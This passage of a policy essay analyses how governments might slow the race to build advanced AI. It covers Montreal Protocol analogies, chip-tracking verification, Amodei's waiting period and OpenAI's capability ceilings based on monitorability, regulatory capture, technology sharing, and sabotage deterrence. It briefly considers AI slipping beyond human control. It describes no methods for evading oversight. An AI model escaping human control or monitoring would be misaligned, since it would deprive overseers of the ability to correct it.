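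Chinese developers would have less to lose. They have a large market at home, and the two countries sell each other few AI services. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, don't offer their models in China. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so there is often no sale for a foreign government to block.

A sales ban would also leave developers free to use their best models themselves. A company can't do much with CFCs that it isn't allowed to sell, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to do research or write software. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning products that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with them, but experts advised that this was not feasible. It would be at least as hard to tell whether a banned AI model had helped to design a product.

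Advanced chips and cloud computing give the United States more power over Chinese developers. But the American restrictions aim to preserve a lead, and China can't end them by adopting safety rules. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans stopped applying to a country once it joined. To use its restrictions in the same way, the United States would have to offer China chips or cloud access in return for following a common rule, and so give up part of its lead. China could also retaliate by restricting minerals that chipmakers need.

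Even a strong threat of lost trade may not outweigh what a country gains by staying out. In the example with eleven countries, joining is never worthwhile if it costs more than 10, because a country has only ten trading partners to lose. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage from AI might accept losing any market to get it.

DuPont and the American banks expected limits at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face them too. American AI developers face few costly rules at home, and the EU has postponed some of its own, so developers have less reason to ask for the same rules abroad. A strict American law could therefore make an international agreement more likely, even though companies would oppose the law by citing competition from China.

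AI also has no equivalent of the CFC substitutes. CFC makers could sell their customers something else that kept food cold. AI designed for a single task, such as predicting protein shapes, can replace a general model for some purposes, but not for most of what customers pay for. Developers that had to stop at a certain level of capability could keep selling their existing models, but would lose the growth that investors are paying for.

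There is also no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. The Montreal Protocol gives each chemical a number for how much ozone it destroys, so a tonne of one fire-extinguishing gas counts as ten tonnes of the most common CFCs. The AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is closer to Basel's risk weights than to the ozone numbers. It is easy to apply, but two models trained with the same number of calculations can differ greatly in danger, and a developer that distils a larger model can get much of its ability with far less training.

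A crude measure may be good enough at first if members can improve it quickly. The Montreal Protocol's members adjusted or amended it seven times in its first eleven years. For chemicals already on the list, they could tighten the limits by a majority vote that bound every member without new ratification. AI methods change faster than refrigerants, so a limit on AI would need a procedure at least as quick.

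## What would have to hold for the race to slow

Governments could change several of the conditions that keep developers hurrying, though they can't copy the Montreal Protocol for AI. Rivals would be more willing to slow down if they agreed that the danger is high, if each could check what the others were doing, and if a common rule limited the pace of development as well as setting safety procedures. It would also help if the consequences of losing the race were milder and those of breaking out of an agreement were more severe. None of these conditions fully holds in December 2026.

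### A shared belief in the danger

The models of two rival states suggest that a government has little reason to slow down if it thinks AI is safe, and that a more worried rival that knows this also has less reason to slow down.

The heads of American AI companies now say publicly that the danger is high. Amodei and Altman each published a proposal for limits on AI on 30 November 2026. According to the Axios article that Ya Libnan republished, Demis Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week there was "no path forward without regulation".

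The Trump administration is less worried. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, as saying that concern about AI is "becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. He would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, rather than official approval of models. The EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December.

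Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but no company can pay more than it owns, so liability does little to prevent the largest disasters. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that the existing liability rules should stay but are not enough without regulation.

Better evidence might narrow the disagreement, especially if people can believe it without having to trust a company. METR recently estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help with coding. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence because it might help other companies. Without that evidence, a sceptic in Washington or Beijing can't check METR's reasoning.

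A mathematical result is easier to check. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough to prompt an emergency review group. If Anthropic publishes the method in full, mathematicians in any country can test it.

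Fear can also speed up a race. Amodei takes the danger seriously but writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. A government that believes AI is extremely powerful might try to build it before its rival does. Restraint requires each government to fear losing control of its own AI, because fear of what a rival would do with a working AI pushes it to race.

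### Checking what a rival is doing

Forbidden training is easier to detect if it needs a lot of computing power. Suppose a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The table shows roughly what a developer would need to finish a training run in 290 days.

| Calculations in the training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
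| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |

Training a frontier model takes about 10²⁷ calculations, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. A data centre with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as about 100,000 American homes, and satellites can see its cooling equipment and power lines, but a thousand chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Satellites, electricity data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or no help from the country under suspicion. Inspectors need its permission to visit data centres, chip factories or AI developers. A third group relies on chips that report their location or activity, which requires rules about the chips themselves.

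A satellite can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to find out without making developers reveal their models:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a coded fingerprint of the model in its memory.
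3. Developers keep records of how they trained each model. Inspectors take fingerprints from some of the chips and check that the records account for them.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a developer secretly uses 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden training run. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that took part.

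*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. But engineers still have to build and stress-test many of these technologies.

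Progress in algorithms is much harder to observe. A researcher may find a more efficient training method in a small experiment that no satellite or electricity meter would pick up. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, in four years a developer could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁷ model with about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Around 1,200 of the chips in the table could do that in 290 days. Governments could lower the legal limit to keep up, but they would then have to inspect many more businesses. Monitoring chips can therefore support an agreement for some years, but probably not indefinitely.

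American companies have started to let outsiders check some of their work. Evaluators now work inside Anthropic, although thezvi writes that AI companies are not giving evaluators the same full access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property. The United States and China have no agreement to inspect each other's chips or data centres.

### A rule about speed

A developer can follow every safety procedure and still go as fast as before. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes limiting speed from pausing completely. He considers a pause a blunder if developers later resume in a worse position. "Pacing" means adjusting the speed of AI progress to what security and institutions can handle. He complains that nobody knows what this would involve in practice.

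In Gan's model, slowing down reduces the total danger only if safety research makes enough progress in the meantime. Part of the danger comes from training a more powerful AI system and part from having a powerful system in use, and a slower developer keeps each system in use for longer. If safety research achieved nothing, developers would have no reason to slow down, whether they were racing or bound by a common rule.

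Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for an American law, which UA.News describes in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it. They also report serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the regulator can block the release of a dangerous one.
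3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts work inside each company with the same access as employees, much as supervisors do in banks.
4. **A waiting period.** A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. An agency can extend the wait, and there are narrow exceptions for safety work.
5. **A limit on the frontier.** The law either caps the computing power that developers spend on capabilities or prohibits them from training and deploying models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the capability levels and would let an agency set them.

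A waiting period delays the next model by less than its full length, because the developer can keep working with its older models. If the new model would make research *m* times as fast, a wait of *D* days causes a delay of

*D* × (1 − 1/*m*)

A 90-day wait therefore delays research by 45 days if the new model would double the speed of research, but by only about eight days if it would increase the speed by 10 percent. The rule would slow developers most when AI was speeding up its own development most. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

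Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If research speed doubled, the wait would set the company back one week. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic also decides which work counts as exempt safety research. A developer could weaken a legal waiting period by similarly deciding which of its work is exempt, or by making many small improvements, each too minor to trigger the wait.

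### OpenAI's ceiling

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They would start with monitorability, the ability of people to see and understand what a model is doing. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable.

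OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 16 has a perplexity of 16. But models divide text into pieces of different lengths, which affects the score. A model that predicts the same text equally well in pieces half as long gives each piece a probability of 1 in 4, so its perplexity is 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News.

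A regulator could make perplexity scores comparable between companies by requiring them all to use the same texts and to measure perplexity per character. A harder problem is that two models can predict text equally well when only one has had extra training in hacking. OpenAI accepts that thresholds would also need other tests.

The two proposals have similar thresholds but differ in who would enforce them.

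| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a limit | Reaching a capability level, or training a significantly more powerful model | Reaching a capability threshold, measured partly by perplexity |
| What a developer needs to continue | Adequate safeguards, or the end of the waiting period | Adequate safeguards, starting with monitorability |
| Who decides | A government agency | Not specified |
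| What happens after a violation | The agency can block training or deployment | Not specified |

A developer with excellent safeguards could pass a capability threshold without waiting, but one that arrived early without them would have to stop, so there would be less to gain from rushing ahead on capability alone. Companies would instead compete to prove that their models were safe. In the worked example that Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The forecasters estimate, based on their own judgement, that this would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent.

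Neither proposal is law. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects Congress to be more active after the Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though they may face opposition from the White House.

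According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

### Would the rules protect Anthropic from competition?

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company's attempt to shape the rules to its own advantage. He argues that large developers can easily afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while companies with many small, customised models can't. To use invented figures, compliance costs of $50 million a year would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but half of revenue for one with sales of $100 million.

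More specifically, Sacks objects to a draft law that Anthropic's lobbyists had been promoting in Congress. OhmyNews reports him as saying that it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what frontier models use. Sacks says that a start-up that adapted an open-weight model of that size would presumably have to follow all the rules too. After the draft leaked in October, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise it, according to UA.News, though the changes concerned whether federal rules would override state laws.

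Raising the threshold would address much of this criticism, as would exempting companies that only adapt someone else's model. But a threshold of 10²⁷ would soon miss dangerous models if training kept getting more efficient. Axios reports that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly those that anyone can download and change. Anthropic's figure of 10²⁵ also has a precedent in the EU's AI Act.

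The charge is more convincing against paperwork than against limits on speed. A waiting period or capability threshold mostly restricts companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, though it could still protect a leader from its closest pursuers. An opinion article in OhmyNews finds the timing suspicious because, by some assessments, Google's Gemini 4 had just outperformed Claude and ChatGPT in coding and other areas. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, is less suspicious. He thinks companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, while the AI debate is public and most people distrust the industry.

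Even honest regulators would struggle to define "adequate safeguards". thezvi worries that companies could game their risk reports. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy for its own use. A waiting period is easier to enforce because anyone with access to the company can count days. But it delays careful and careless developers equally.

### Making it less costly to lose

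Developers have less reason to hurry if second place is still worth having. In Gan's model, if the winner got a quarter of the industry's eventual value instead of half, racing developers would cut their research share from 50 to about 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. It would also fall to 49 percent if a month's head start improved a developer's odds only half as much.

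Sharing technology could reduce how much states lose by coming second. In the earlier example from RAND's model, the first country to build AGI gets 10 and the other gets 2, so accelerating alone is worth 3.2. If the winner shared enough of its technology to give the loser 6, accelerating would be worth only 1.6. A smaller danger would then be enough to deter both countries from accelerating, even if neither could inspect the other.

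The winner of the race could refuse to share its technology afterward. To avoid this problem, the leader could share its technology year by year in return for restraint, and stop if it discovered a secret project. Suppose, using invented figures, that a follower gets benefits worth 2 a year from access to the leader's models and would get 1 a year by racing on its own. A secret project would add 0.5 a year until the leader discovered it, after which the follower would race on its own for good. If the follower values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's, a secret project leaves it worse off on average when the chance of discovery is above 6 percent a year.

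If access were worth only 1.2 a year, the chance of discovery would have to be above 28 percent. A generous offer can therefore make up for weak verification, but not for the chance of a decisive strategic advantage. If the secret project were worth 10 a year instead of 0.5, the follower would cheat even if it expected the leader to find out within a year.

Amodei suggested something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would first secure a lead in AI, then offer the benefits to countries that gave up competing with it. To accept, China would have to trust the coalition to keep sharing once the coalition no longer had to. The Trump administration also isn't offering to share, and the president has said that a leader doesn't open up its technology.

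### If everyone published everything

Gan considers a more radical form of sharing, in which every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. All of them would then work from the same knowledge and reach each new level of capability together.

If developers published every finding, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve a developer's chance of winning the prize. Publication would also remove the hazard externality among them. When three developers work separately, each counts only its own third of the loss. When they share every finding, one developer's research advances all three equally, so that developer also gets only a third of the benefit of arriving earlier. It therefore weighs the benefit against the danger in the same proportion as the whole industry would.

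In Gan's calibration, developers would therefore choose the same pace as under a common rule, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent.

This result depends on immediate and complete publication. If a developer could keep its findings secret for three months, that head start would raise its chance of winning from 33 to about 39 percent. Developers would then have a reason to hurry again and to keep their best ideas out of the shared pool altogether.

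Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings. Criminals and reckless developers could also use them, and would not slow down just because the original three did. Publishing a method is less dangerous than publishing a finished model's weights, but it still makes a dangerous model cheaper to build. Publishing only safety research would avoid most of this danger but leave the contest for the prize in place.

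AI companies are moving in the opposite direction. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei wants better protection for confidential information about algorithms and stricter measures against distillation. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity over time, which would show rivals how far ahead it is without teaching them how to catch up. If rivals are already close, this information could lead them to take more risks, according to the models by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

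### Making it costly to break out

A country that leaves an agreement to race ahead needs advanced chips, which very few companies can provide. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips. If other countries double their computing power every six months, the rate Gan assumes, a country that starts level with them but can't add chips would have a sixteenth of their computing power after two years.

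Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, according to InfoCom. thezvi lists the Chip Security Act among the bills Amodei supports. The Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are, which could also help inspectors check compliance with an international agreement.

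U.S. export controls on chips slow China down without rewarding it for restraint, and they encourage it to develop its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the United States will no longer be able to bargain by threatening to withhold chips or offering to supply them. A government has more reliable control over chips at home, where it could order suppliers and cloud companies to cut off a developer that exceeded a limit on the pace of AI development.

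Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a harsher deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert hacking and bombing the data centres if that failed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat already exists because AI projects are easy to find and damage. They think it could keep any one state from racing to superintelligence alone.

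In the earlier illustration of two rival states, where a catastrophe is as bad as a victory is good, a state's expected payoff is 0.63 if it races alone and 0.5 under mutual restraint. If sabotage left the racer with nothing, a 21 percent chance of it would be enough to make racing worse than restraint. But if sabotage only returned both states to mutual restraint, the threat would not deter racing, because a state would lose nothing by trying.

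The threat of sabotage must also be believable. The state that holds back expects a payoff of −0.035 if its rival races and 0.5 if it can restore mutual restraint. If sabotage could start a war that would mean a loss of 10, the state should carry it out only if the chance of war is below about 5 percent. That limit rises to about 11 percent when a catastrophe is five times as bad as a victory is good. Greater fear of AI would therefore make the threat more believable, but also make states more willing to risk a war.

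A government might also attack by mistake, because there is no agreed definition of a bid for dominance and it is hard to tell from outside what a data centre is doing. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a RAND paper by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questions whether such threats would be stabilising. States that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide their data centres or build them underground, which would make an agreement harder to verify. Cutting off a cheat's chip supply is slower than bombing its data centres, but a government can reverse it if the accusation turns out to be false.

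### What one government could do alone

Several of these conditions depend on one another. A limit on training works between rival countries only if each can check that the other is complying, and inspectors can check large training runs only if they know where the chips are. Governments will probably also need to fear losing control of their own AI before they accept inspections that could expose military or commercial secrets.

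Other measures conflict with each other. For example, the United States can't both publish every advance in AI and keep those advances from China. It could, however, offer China advanced chips that inspectors can track, in return for a limit on training. China would then have less to lose by holding back, inspectors would know where many of its chips were, and the United States could stop deliveries if China cheated. But China could keep the chips it had already received, and the United States would give up some of its lead. Small, regular deliveries would reduce the risk to both sides.

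A government can offer evidence on its own, though it can't create a shared belief or mutual verification alone. China or the United States could report an embarrassing accident or invite foreign inspectors into a data centre before the other agreed to do the same. Either could also set rules for its own companies. The United States has the most scope to do so, because it has the leading developers and a large influence over the chip supply.

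An American speed limit would shrink the country's lead. Suppose American developers produce two new generations of models a year and a 90-day waiting period delays each by 45 days. They would lose three months a year, so a lead of six and a half months would last just over two years if Chinese developers kept their present pace. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers rely heavily on American work, the lead would last longer. The United States could try the waiting period for a year, see whether Chinese progress slowed too, and still have a lead of more than three months.
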